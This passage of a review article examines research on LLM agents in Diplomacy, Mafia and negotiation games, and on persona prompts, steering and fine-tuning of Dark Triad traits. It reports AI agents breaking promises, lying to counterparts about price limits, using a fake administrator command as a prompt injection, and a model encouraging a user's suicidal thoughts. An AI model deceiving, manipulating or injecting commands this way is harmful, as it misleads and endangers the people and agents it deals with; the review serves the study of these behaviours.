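To check the labels, three of the researchers annotated 128 messages themselves. Their average agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best judge, the small model Qwen3-8B, was given both instructions and examples. It agreed with the researchers moderately well, and better than crowd workers did. Apologies and compliments were easy to recognise, but personal thoughts were difficult.

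All eight correlations are positive partly because players who wrote more used more of every tactic. When the researchers adjusted for the amount of text, discussing moves and building rapport still had the strongest positive associations with success, while the associations for reassurance and sharing information became negative. These results don't fit very well with their conclusion that factual and logical appeals work best and that players are sceptical of emotional ones, since rapport is one of the emotional tactics and sharing information is not.

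The direction of cause is also unclear, because a player in a strong position may attract more allies and so have more friendly conversations. Comparing players with the same number of supply centres partly addresses this, and eventual winners still used more tactics than losers, most clearly when they held five or six centres. But the labels don't record whether a message was honest, so a player building a real alliance and one preparing a betrayal could both score highly on rapport.

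The researchers also had three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters write replies in 1,000 situations from the human games. All three offered fewer personal thoughts and less reassurance than people did. They rarely joked or teased, and they sounded surer of their plans than people, who often hedged or admitted they might change their minds. The model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model was the least like people, particularly in how it discussed moves and shared information.

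Fine-tuning on 18,420 messages from successful human players made the models write more like people, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. Li, Ng and colleagues didn't test whether the fine-tuned models won more games. The models are also small, so the differences may not apply to current leading ones.

### General-purpose models and their promises

Cicero needed special training, but in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built a program that describes the board in text so that ordinary LLMs can play. They tested 13 models as France, in 20 games each, against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher.

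The study also tracked promises for four models, over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o found the promises in France's messages, and another checked whether the orders that followed kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two in between. These rates aren't comparable with Cicero's, which are a share of all messages rather than of promises.

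| Share of promises broken | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The kinds of promises Kimi K2 made explain little of its high overall rate of broken promises. It made many promises to attack together, which all the models tended to break, but with Gemini's mix of promises it would still have broken about 48%.

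Duffy and colleagues call these broken promises betrayals and suggest that the models understood which promises would limit them most. Incompetence could explain part of the pattern. A player can often keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas supporting an ally requires a precise order, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. The second judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The reliability check compared GPT-4o only with itself at different settings, so it shows that the judge was fairly consistent but doesn't show whether its judgments were correct.

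Duffy and colleagues also measured how aggressive the models' messages sounded. Kimi K2 was aggressive from early on, Qwen3 became more aggressive as the game progressed, and Gemini and Mistral-Small stayed calm throughout. A calm tone didn't guarantee reliability. Mistral-Small's overall rate was about 46%, much closer to Kimi K2's than to Gemini's, when the rates in the table are weighted by how often it made each kind of promise.

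Friendly relations may also hurt a player's score. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew. It beat Kimi K2's score by 3.1 points without conversation (*p* = 0.021) but by only 0.65 with it (*p* = 0.79). Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends. This is plausible, but they don't report testing whether the difference between the two leads is statistically significant.

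### Telling an agent to lie, apologise or attack

In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships by one of six methods: reason, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake administrator's command that told the recipient to obey. They tried each method 20 times with each of three models as Turkey, while Mistral-Small played all the other powers.

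The fake command, a prompt injection like the one in Vaccaro and colleagues' bargaining competition, succeeded 31% of the time, and lying succeeded 11% of the time. Apologies also did clearly better than reason, empathy or fairness, which hardly worked.

Success here meant that the recipient stopped describing Turkey as an enemy, even if it moved only one step to "unfriendly". The experiment doesn't show whether the recipient then treated Turkey any better on the board. The only target was one small model, Mistral-Small, so the results may reflect its weaknesses more than how persuasion works in general.

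Duffy and colleagues also rewrote the prompts to make models play more aggressively, because the models were wasting turns by ordering units to hold their positions. In the mildest version, they told the models to put their own attacks first. In the strongest, they told them that holding meant a "0% WIN RATE" and compared their units to conquistadors. The share of Mistral-Small's orders that were holds fell from 58.9% with the original prompt to 45.8%, 40.8% and 24.1% as the wording became stronger.

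With the strongest prompt, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three of ten. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 50 comparisons. But the new prompt also gave better examples of support orders, so aggression may not explain all of the improvement. The rewritten prompts clearly changed the agents' decisions, but Duffy and colleagues don't report whether the prompts also made the agents' messages more hostile or led them to break more promises.

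*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses persona prompts in a variant of Diplomacy set in ancient China. Seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each play a different state, with a persona based on historical and philosophical texts. Each persona is tied to one state, and the states start with different territories and between two and four units. If one state betrays its allies more than another, the cause could therefore be its persona, its starting position or both.

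## Fixed personas: whether an assigned character changes words, bargains or moves

Unlike in the Diplomacy variant set in ancient China, other researchers have tested personas on players in comparable positions. Each player kept the same persona for the whole game. These personas clearly changed how agents talked and what prices they accepted. In a board game about conquest, though, a persona's traits predicted the agent's results only after researchers used a questionnaire to score them numerically.

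### Nervous players in Mafia

*MafiaPersona*, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether agents keep up a persona when showing it could make them lose. Seven LLM agents play Mafia, each with a persona based on personality psychology. The game is set up so that players who reveal their trait in speech are less likely to survive. An agent playing only to win would therefore hide its trait.

Each persona prompt has three layers: trait, behaviour and game context. An invented example is a player who worries constantly (trait), hesitates and over-explains (behaviour), and panics when accused (game context).

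A persona high in neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, made agents more nervous in all five model families tested (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and xAI). Effect sizes ranged from *d* = 1.80 to *d* = 4.07. If the scores follow bell curves, a random score from a neurotic agent would be higher than one from the comparison group about 90% of the time at the low end and 99.8% at the high end. These effects are very large by the standards of research on people, though copies of one model vary much less than people do. The agents may also have been following a direct instruction, if the behaviour layer told them to sound nervous.

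The researchers registered 102 predictions in advance, and 67 (65.7%) matched the results, so a persona's description is only a moderate guide to how the agent will behave. The reported *p*-value of 0.002 is what a test against a 50% chance rate would give, so the predictions were probably about the direction of each effect.

The five model families agreed quite well. For 46 combinations of a persona and a measured quality, the effect had the same direction in all five. Chance alone would produce such a match in only one combination in 16, so it would take more than 700 combinations to produce 46.

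Two independent methods of identifying an agent's persona agreed only 26.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Corrected for chance, the agreement was about 0.08 out of a possible 1. That is very poor, though unlikely to be just luck (*p* < 0.001).

The 20% baseline suggests that there were five equally common personas. If both methods had always recognised the neurotic one and guessed at random among the other four, they would have agreed 40% of the time. So at least one method probably often missed the neurotic persona. A persona can evidently be obvious in averages over many games and still be hard to recognise in a particular player.

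### Reasoning that doesn't match the speech

*MafiaPersona* also compared what agents said with 697 traces of their written reasoning. Some signs of a persona appeared in the reasoning but not in the speech. Signs of impression management (trying to control how others see you) were stronger in speech than in reasoning. The effects went in the same direction in 11 of 13 comparisons, so speech and reasoning apparently differed more in the strength of the effects than in their direction.

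Someone who read only the public messages would therefore underestimate some traits and overestimate others. But the reasoning doesn't necessarily show what the agent is really like. The agent may repeat parts of its persona prompt while reasoning, then leave them out of its messages because the game penalises them.

*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) includes a negotiation that shows how far an agent's words can differ from its private reasoning. A seller with a "desperate" persona has an item that cost 40 units of a fictional currency. In its private reasoning, it plans to open at 80 and act desperate. When the buyer later offers 48, the seller notes that this would give it a profit of 8. Then, acting as if on the verge of tears, it tells the buyer that 50 is its "absolute rock bottom price" and that anything less would make it default on its loans.

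In its private reasoning, the buyer at first dismisses the pleading as a tactic. By the end, it believes the seller's fabricated claim, concluding that the seller's emotional state "suggests this is truly their bottom line", and pays 50.

### Who got better prices

Jeon and colleagues ran 1,737 of these negotiations with six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The buyer could pay up to 60, so there were 20 units to divide. They counted a price above 50 as a win for the seller and a price below 50 as a win for the buyer. Each persona played about 250 games in each role:

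| Persona | Average price as seller | Wins as seller | Average price as buyer | Wins as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 33% | 51.0 | 48% |
| Competitive | 56.0 | 65% | 46.4 | 63% |
| Cunning | 55.1 | 64% | 47.0 | 62% |
| Selfish | 51.6 | 51% | 49.0 | 55% |
| Desperate | 47.5 | 44% | 46.7 | 61% |
| Cooperative | 43.9 | 16% | 52.4 | 42% |
| Altruistic | 43.6 | 15% | 52.3 | 44% |

Competitive sellers got 8.4 units more than sellers without a persona, or about two-fifths of the total possible gain. Competitive buyers paid 4.6 units less than buyers without a persona. With 250 games per persona, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so these advantages are clearly real. The small losses of cooperative and altruistic buyers could be due to chance.

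In Anthropic's Project Deal, by contrast, people's requests for aggressive bargaining had no detectable effect on prices. One likely reason for the difference is that Jeon and colleagues' personas included instructions about money. Their competitive buyer, for example, is a "cutthroat negotiator" told to spend as little as possible. As with EvoEmo's emotion labels, the prompt may have changed the offers as well as the tone.

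The desperate persona helped buyers but didn't raise sellers' average price. This may be partly because of the prompt's wording. In the printed example, the desperate seller is told to beg "to lower the ZUP you have to spend" (ZUP is the currency), which only makes sense for a buyer.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the persona. Sellers' win rates ranged from 5% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 68% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) across models, compared with 15% to 65% across personas. Jeon and colleagues also estimated that personas influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's selling prices about two and a half times as much as GPT-4 Turbo's.

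### Did cunning agents deceive more?

Jeon and colleagues didn't count lies or other deceptive tactics, so we don't know whether deception increased. They define the cunning persona as one that uses deception and misleading information, and the desperate persona as one that exaggerates its hardship, so if those agents did deceive more, they were following instructions.

Cunning agents negotiated prices almost exactly as good as those of competitive agents in both roles. Competitive agents may have lied too, but explicit permission to mislead brought no noticeable gain over hard bargaining.

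A fair test would also need to measure how much agents deceive without a cunning persona. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) gave agents ordinary characters, such as a budget-conscious shopper and a market vendor selling rice. In some negotiations, one agent received both sides' price limits and the other received only its own. An LLM judge scored the better-informed agent's honesty about its own limit from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means fully helpful, even against its own interest.

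All five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they were better informed than the other side. In one example, a seller whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. A cunning persona would therefore start from a low level of honesty and could mainly add outright lying.

The misleading claims didn't earn these agents a better deal either. Better-informed sellers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 29% of the available gains, and the less-informed buyers got 70%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the same pattern in every model, although game theory predicts the opposite. Informed agents tended to concede towards the ambitious opening offers of opponents who didn't know their limits.

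### Agreeable and aggressive characters

Personas based on a single trait can also change whether agents reach a deal. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), GPT-4o agents with low agreeableness moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, almost as often as ordinary agents (95%), but they accepted an offer in only 1% of runs.

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), highly agreeable agents conceded more in a refund negotiation. Their concessions rose to over 40% by the final turns, while those of agents low in agreeableness stayed below 10% for most of the conversation.

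*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compared models with human negotiators in a dispute between a buyer and a seller. GPT-4 agents scored worse the more agreeable they were, but none of the human negotiators' personality traits was significantly related to their scores. An agent with a persona may therefore exaggerate how much a trait affects the way people negotiate.

A persona can also make a model's bargaining inconsistent. In *Kiss up, Kick down*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku a picture of a fantasy character to represent them, then had them divide money with a partner. The more aggressive the picture, the harsher their language and the more money they demanded. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of aggressiveness, GPT-4o demanded about $0.86 more and Haiku about $1.66 more. But models with aggressive pictures were also more likely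 to accept an unfair offer of 25%. Human players showed the reverse pattern in the earlier study on which Sun and colleagues based theirs.

Some models barely respond to a persona. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* gave 20 characters to four small models in a game where each player secretly chooses to share a prize or take it all. Both players shared in about 74% of rounds. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, shared in nearly every round of most sessions, even though the characters included a profit-seeker and a man bent on revenge. The "analytical" characters, rather than the selfish ones, were the most likely to exploit their partner, but only two characters were analytical, so this may not mean much.

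### PERIL: turning a character into a strategy

Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, tested personas in PERIL, a Risk-like game in which players place armies, attack neighbouring regions and try to conquer the whole map. Players do not negotiate, so a persona can help only by changing the moves.

Before the game, the LLM sets a weight from 0 to 100 for each of a list of simple rules, such as "attack if you have at least twice as many units". On each turn, the program, rather than the LLM, scores every legal move using these weights and draws one at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely.

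Licato and colleagues compared two ways of setting the weights. In the direct method, the LLM read the persona and the rules and wrote down a number for each rule. The other method put a questionnaire in between:

1. **Questions.** GPT-4 drafted a list of first-person statements, which the researchers edited. One is "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions."
2. **Answers.** An LLM playing the persona rated each statement from "very false" (−2 points) to "very true" (+2). It did not see the game's rules or how the answers would affect them.
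3. **Points.** The program added each answer to the rules that fit the statement and subtracted it from the rules that conflict with it. Agreeing with the statement above adds points to rules that favour attacking weak opponents and takes them from rules that favour attacking strong ones.
4. **Weights.** The program divided each rule's points by the maximum possible to get a score *r*, then converted it into a weight:

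weight = 5 + 47.5*r* if *r* is positive, or 5 + 0.1*r* if it is zero or negative

As printed, the formula gives a weight of 52.5 to a rule the persona strongly favours (*r* = 1), 5 to a neutral rule and 4.9 to a rule it strongly opposes. The last figure may result from a misprint, but if the formula is correct, the questionnaire can make an agent favour a rule but can hardly make it avoid one.

Suppose two attacks are possible and each fits one rule. If the persona half-favours one rule (*r* = 0.5) and half-opposes the other, the weights are 28.75 and 4.95, so the program chooses the favoured attack about 85% of the time.

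The researchers picked 50 varied personas from a large public collection, and GPT-4o-mini rated each one for traits such as strategic thinking. The personas then played one another in tournaments of 1,225 two-player games. The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with success in two tournaments per method, with GPT-4o setting the weights:

| Trait | Questionnaire | Direct method |
|---|---|---|
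| Strategic thinker | 0.49, 0.40 | 0.08, 0.05 |
| Military or similar expertise | 0.41, 0.44 | 0.12, 0.03 |
| Likely to be good at PERIL | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.11, 0.02 |
| Risk-taker | 0.14, 0.07 | 0.09, 0.02 |

With the questionnaire, personas that sounded strategic did better. In one tournament, a geopolitical strategist came first and a child laughing at a street performer came last. A person afraid of throwing things away also finished in the top five, ahead of 45 others. Results were broadly similar for Mistral-Small and Llama 4, but weaker for the small Llama 3 model.

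Licato and colleagues conclude that strategic personas improve performance if they are translated through a questionnaire. The tournaments show only that the questionnaire makes the differences between players match their descriptions better. We can't tell whether a strategist beats an agent with no persona, because every player had one, or whether the questionnaire produces stronger players, because players built with it never faced players built without it.

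The rankings were also unstable. They correlated at only 0.28 between the two questionnaire tournaments, compared with 0.52 for the direct method. So the direct method produced some lasting differences in strength, but they had little to do with whether the persona sounded strategic. Many of the rules were also irrelevant because each game had only two players, and a player with one opponent can't choose between attacking the strongest and the weakest.

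### When a description is enough

Licato and colleagues suspect that persona prompts alone mostly change the style of a model's text. A more recent, non-adversarial experiment found that a character description can change important decisions. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department in which seven agents discussed 20 real cases of spinal-cord compression in the neck. They kept the medical evidence the same and changed only the personas of the deputy and the chair, who made the decision. Some prompts set out rules of conduct, while others described only personality and didn't mention treatment or tests.

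| Chair's behaviour | No persona | Autocratic, rules | Autocratic, traits only | Avoidant, rules | Avoidant, traits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to operate now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% | 2% | 15% |

The trait descriptions kept 57% of the autocratic persona's effect on this decision and 76% of the avoidant persona's. They mostly changed the timing of surgery, which the chair still planned in every case.

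Trait descriptions alone did not reproduce the worst behaviour. Under the autocratic rules, only 40% of the chair's plans included a fallback, compared with 98% without a persona and 100% with the trait description. Under the avoidant rules, the chair involved the family in the decision in 78% of runs, compared with only 7.5% under the trait description, even though that description included being drawn to spreading responsibility. Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have made the models less likely to break norms of good practice unless instructed to.

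The wording of a persona may explain why it was enough in the hospital but not in PERIL. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same structure and four types of action, but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much variation as the persona did in how often agents read documents, talked to characters or ran tests. Personas still affected behaviour within a story, but most had different effects in different stories.

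The exceptions were personas whose wording matched an available action. An agent that "prefers learning through conversation" talked more in every story, while one given to "high-level thinking" showed no consistent pattern. When Wang and colleagues replaced the action words in one such persona with abstract ones, its consistency across stories fell by 95%.

On this account, the obvious choice for an impatient chair is to operate now. It is less obvious how a geopolitical strategist would weight dozens of rules about moving armies, so the questionnaire is needed to connect the persona to the weights. The competitive haggler's prompt already includes the action, pushing for a better price.

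A persona prompt therefore reliably changes an agent's wording, at least on average. It is likely to change a decision when the description points to one of the available choices, but how much depends heavily on the model. Its effect on truthfulness is much less certain. If deception works like the hospital chair's bad habits, describing an agent as sly might make it bargain harder without making it lie more, whereas telling it to mislead people would make it do both. Jeon and colleagues' cunning persona combined the description with the instruction, so the effects of the two can't be separated in their results.

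## Manipulative personas set inside a model by steering or fine-tuning

Researchers can set a persona inside a model by changing its activations (steering) or its weights (fine-tuning), instead of describing the persona in a prompt. Two studies from 2026 did this with the Dark Triad, psychologists' name for three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Steering made a model more exploitative but apparently no more deceptive, while fine-tuning led models to tell more lies. The evidence that steering didn't increase deception is weaker than it seems, because the main test of deception didn't measure honesty in that model.

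### Finding a trait in a model's activations

Much of this research builds on persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one:

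1. **Contrast.** Researchers write prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that suppress it, then ask the model the same questions under both. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
2. **Filter.** An LLM judge scores the answers, and the researchers keep those that are coherent and clearly fit their prompt.
3. **Average.** At one layer of the model (one of its successive processing stages), they average the activations over each set of answers.
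4. **Subtract.** The vector is the average with the trait minus the average without it. Subtracting removes most of what the two sets share, such as being about wallets.

To steer the model, a program adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at that layer while the model writes. Suppose the layer had only three activations, averaging (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) with the trait and (0.5, 0.5, 1.4) without it. The vector is the difference, (1.5, 0, −0.4), and steering with a strength of 2 adds (3.0, 0, −0.8). Real models have thousands of activations per layer. Steering too strongly makes a model's text incoherent.

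Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at different points in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and they could still steer the finished model. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that later training brings out a character the model can already simulate.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped hundreds of characters in three models, including Llama 3.3 70B. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the model's default Assistant. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users tended to move the models away from the Assistant, and in one simulated conversation Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping activations within a normal range along the direction that tracks resemblance to the Assistant reduced harmful responses.

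Some traits are much easier to steer than others. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two open models. Of 19 general traits, such as anger and sarcasm, 16 were weak in Qwen3-8B but grew stronger with steering. Only 7 did the same in gpt-oss-20b. Another 7 were already strong in that model without steering, and most of the remaining 5 resisted steering. The standard method couldn't produce an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil examples the method needs.

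### Sounding forgiving and acting forgiving

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested whether steering changes a model's decisions as well as its words. They built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B and had the model divide $100 with another player who had no say in the split. The model gave away $15 on average without steering and as much as $55 with strong steering, when its responses also contained much more language about kindness.

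In one game, the model was steered with a forgiveness vector and chose how much of $100 to send to a partner who had previously kept everything. The money would triple on the way, and the partner could return some of it. With more steering, an LLM judge rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but the model sent less money, so scoring only its language would have given the wrong idea of how its decisions changed. It often sent around $30, which it described as a careful way to rebuild trust.

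### Amplifying three dark features

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, steered Llama 3.3 70B towards the Dark Triad using a sparse autoencoder instead of one vector for a whole trait. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to correspond to a recognisable idea.

The researchers had Llama respond to 140 questionnaire statements, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind, honest one, and looked for the features that differed most between the two sets of answers. They then amplified the top three, which were "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". For comparison, they also amplified three features found by searching the feature labels for words such as "narcissistic", and separately tried a prompt telling the model it was "deeply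 Machiavellian".

In the main test, the model responded to 12 short workplace and personal situations on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores meant darker choices. The model also completed a standard Dark Triad questionnaire and a set of moral dilemmas. The last column below covers the ten dilemmas in which the harm has no good justification.

| Condition | Situations (1–5) | Questionnaire (1–5) | Unjustified harm endorsed |
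|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20% |
| Dark features, strength 0.2 | 1.60 | 2.72 | 18% |
| Dark features, strength 0.4 | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48% |
| Dark features, strength −0.4 | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40% |
| Keyword features, strength 0.4 | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40% |

Scores for the situations rose as the steering got stronger. At full strength, four situations accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. In those four, the model became more willing to report a colleague's error for its own advantage (from 2.0 to 4.0), claim credit for a team's work (2.0 to 4.0), let a convenient misunderstanding continue (2.0 to 3.6) and retaliate against a public insult (2.0 to 3.4).

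Scores stayed at 1.0, the lowest possible, in the two situations classed as deception: letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer. Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separate processes in the model, perhaps because safety training has protected honesty more than other kinds of good behaviour.

Some of their other conclusions don't fit their figures. They say the keyword features changed only how the model described itself, but those features raised its endorsement of unjustified harm almost as much as the dark features did. Turning the dark features down also doubled that endorsement, so part of the change may come from disturbing the model rather than making it more antisocial. They also say the three dark features did more together than the sum of their separate effects, but together they added 0.77 points, while separately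 they added 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, or 0.85 in total.

### How a difference of 0.77 becomes *d* = 10.62

Berg and Lulla report an effect size of 10.62 for the situations. The standard deviations were 0.05 without steering and 0.09 with it, so the calculation is:

*d* = (2.15 − 1.38) / √((0.05² + 0.09²) / 2) = 0.77 / 0.073 ≈ 10.6

The difference is modest, and the steered model's average is still well below the middle of the scale. The effect size is enormous because the standard deviations come from only five runs per condition, in which the same model answered the same 12 questions almost identically. A standard deviation of 0.05 in the average is 0.6 points in the 12-question total, so the runs differed by only about one point on one question. By the same method, a change of just 0.05 points for the keyword features gives an effect size of −1.55, which would conventionally count as very large.

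The steering reliably changed this model's answers to these questions. More runs would make that result more precise, but wouldn't show whether it holds in other situations or for other models. Berg and Lulla also chose the number of features and the steering strength by trying several combinations on the same situations and questionnaire they later used to measure the results.

### Did deception stay the same?

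Two questions are very few for a claim about deception in general, and several of the other questions also involve deception. One is about letting a convenient misunderstanding continue, which leaves someone with a false belief for your own benefit. Another is about claiming credit for a team's work, which usually means misrepresenting who did it. In the moral dilemmas, steering also made the model willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. So some forms of concealment increased, although Berg and Lulla classed them as something else.

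The Machiavellian prompt shows that scores on the two deception questions can rise. An average of 4.83 over 12 questions is a total of 58, two points short of the maximum. If the model answered every question, each deception question must therefore have scored at least 3, up from 1. Deception rose along with exploitation in this case, though a prompt is a much stronger intervention than the steering was.

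Berg and Lulla also used a sender-receiver task, a standard experiment on lying. A sender sees what two options would pay each player, then tells the receiver, who can't see the payoffs, which option pays the receiver more. If Option A pays the sender $5 and the receiver $15, while Option B pays the sender $15 and the receiver $5, a selfish sender would lie and recommend B. Three of the study's six items tested whether the model would lie for its own gain, and the other three tested whether it would tell a truth that helped the receiver.

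The model gave the same answers in every condition, including under the Machiavellian prompt. It also kept recommending Option B when Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options. Such a swap can turn a true recommendation into a lie, so the answers are weak evidence of whether the model was trying to be honest. When allowed to explain itself, the model sometimes said that its choice was better for it, even though both options paid it the same.

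Other attempts to steer deception have had mixed results. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) steered a model along a direction chosen specifically for deception, using prompts that didn't instruct it to deceive. Steering raised the average deception score, as rated by an LLM judge, from 6.2 to 45.9 out of 100, while the text remained mostly coherent. With stronger steering, the score fell to 29.0 and coherence dropped sharply.

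By contrast, *Rift* (2026) reports a direction in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B that could be used to detect lies well but not to produce them. Steering made the model write incoherent fiction, such as replacing "Everest" with "Snowfall". At first this looked like lying in all eight tests, because the answers no longer contained the correct word.

Given these results, tests of three manipulation features don't justify concluding that a model's deception can't be steered. Berg and Lulla's idea could still be right. A stronger test would amplify features chosen for deception and features chosen for exploitation in the same model, and check whether each set changes only its own kind of behaviour.

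### Fine-tuning models on personality questionnaires

Deception did increase in a fine-tuning study that Lulla, Collins and colleagues published two months earlier, *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026). They trained models on answers to questionnaires that psychologists use to measure these traits in people. The Machiavellian set had 36 statements, the narcissistic set 40 and the psychopathic set 64. For OpenAI's models, the team left out 20 of the psychopathy statements because those statements broke the company's usage policies.

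Each training example paired a statement with a short reply, such as "I would answer that I strongly agree with that statement." Each reply was the one that scored highest for the trait. The team rewrote some statements so that half of the replies were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", which prevented a model from simply learning to agree.

Lulla and colleagues trained seven base models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. For each one they made three single-trait versions, a combined "dark" version and four opposites trained on the reverse answers, for a total of 56 fine-tuned models. They tested each five times, using a version of the sender-receiver task with three chances to lie for gain and three to tell a helpful truth:

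| Version | Lies for gain (out of 3) | Helpful truths (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| Machiavellian | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| Combined dark | 1.44 | 2.31 |
| Psychopathic | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| Narcissistic | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| *Choosing at random* | *1.50* | *1.50* |

The narcissistic models lied most, telling on average 0.59 more lies than the base models. That is about 20% of the possible range, and the 0.77-point change in Berg and Lulla's study was 19% of its range. The effect size is about 0.9 here, compared with 10.6 in their study, because these results combine seven base models that differ from one another.

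The ranking of the dark versions is much less certain than the overall increase. Narcissistic models told 0.09 more lies than psychopathic ones, and with about 35 runs of each, the standard error of that difference is around 0.2. Every dark version also scored higher on Machiavellianism than on the other two traits, whichever questionnaire the team used to train it, so the training didn't produce three cleanly separate personalities.

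Lulla and colleagues argue that the link between narcissism and lying mirrors a pattern in people. They gave 277 volunteers the same task, and lying was among the best predictors of narcissism. But their statistical model for narcissism had a cross-validated *R*² of −0.09, meaning its predictions for new people were worse than guessing the average for everyone.

### Why the two studies might disagree

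Fine-tuning may have made some of the models' answers more random. Every dark version moved towards the score that random answers would get on both parts of the task, telling more lies and fewer helpful truths. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the training made the models worse at following instructions, because they became too used to giving very short replies. Randomness could account for much of the increase in lying, but it can't fully explain the models' Dark Triad scores, which rose well past the midpoint of the scale.

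The training data also endorsed lying. The Machiavellian models learned to disagree strongly that "there is no excuse for lying to someone else", so it would not be surprising if they lied more. This explanation fits the narcissistic models less well, because their data was more about leadership and attention, though it did include claims to be good at manipulating people. The team also used a system prompt that told the model to "emulate behavioral patterns associated with specific traits". If only the fine-tuned models received this prompt, it may have caused some of the increase.

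Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and could weaken its safety training, whereas Berg and Lulla left the weights alone and amplified only three features. If safety training protects honesty in particular, this difference could also explain why only fine-tuning increased lying, but neither study tests this.

The simplest explanation is that Berg and Lulla's version of the task couldn't detect a change. Both studies included Llama 3.3 70B, so the most useful comparison would be how often that model lied before and after fine-tuning, but Lulla and colleagues give only averages across all seven models. They could swap the payoffs, as Berg and Lulla did, to check whether the fine-tuned models were choosing their messages strategically.

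### What a personality questionnaire can measure

Both studies checked that the model's personality had changed partly by asking it to describe itself, but such descriptions are often poor guides to behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks that measured risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, among other things. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on its sycophancy.

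More specific questions can predict behaviour better. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a particular task, then gave them that task in the same conversation. Across three of the four tasks, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as similar questions do for people (a correlation of 0.40). Broad personality questions predicted almost nothing.

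For most models, the link between self-descriptions and behaviour disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations, which suggests that the models' earlier answers had influenced them. Llama 3.3 70B was one of two exceptions, so its self-descriptions may be more informative than most, at least when the questions concern a specific behaviour. Persona prompts made models describe themselves more consistently across conversations, but didn't make their behaviour match those descriptions.

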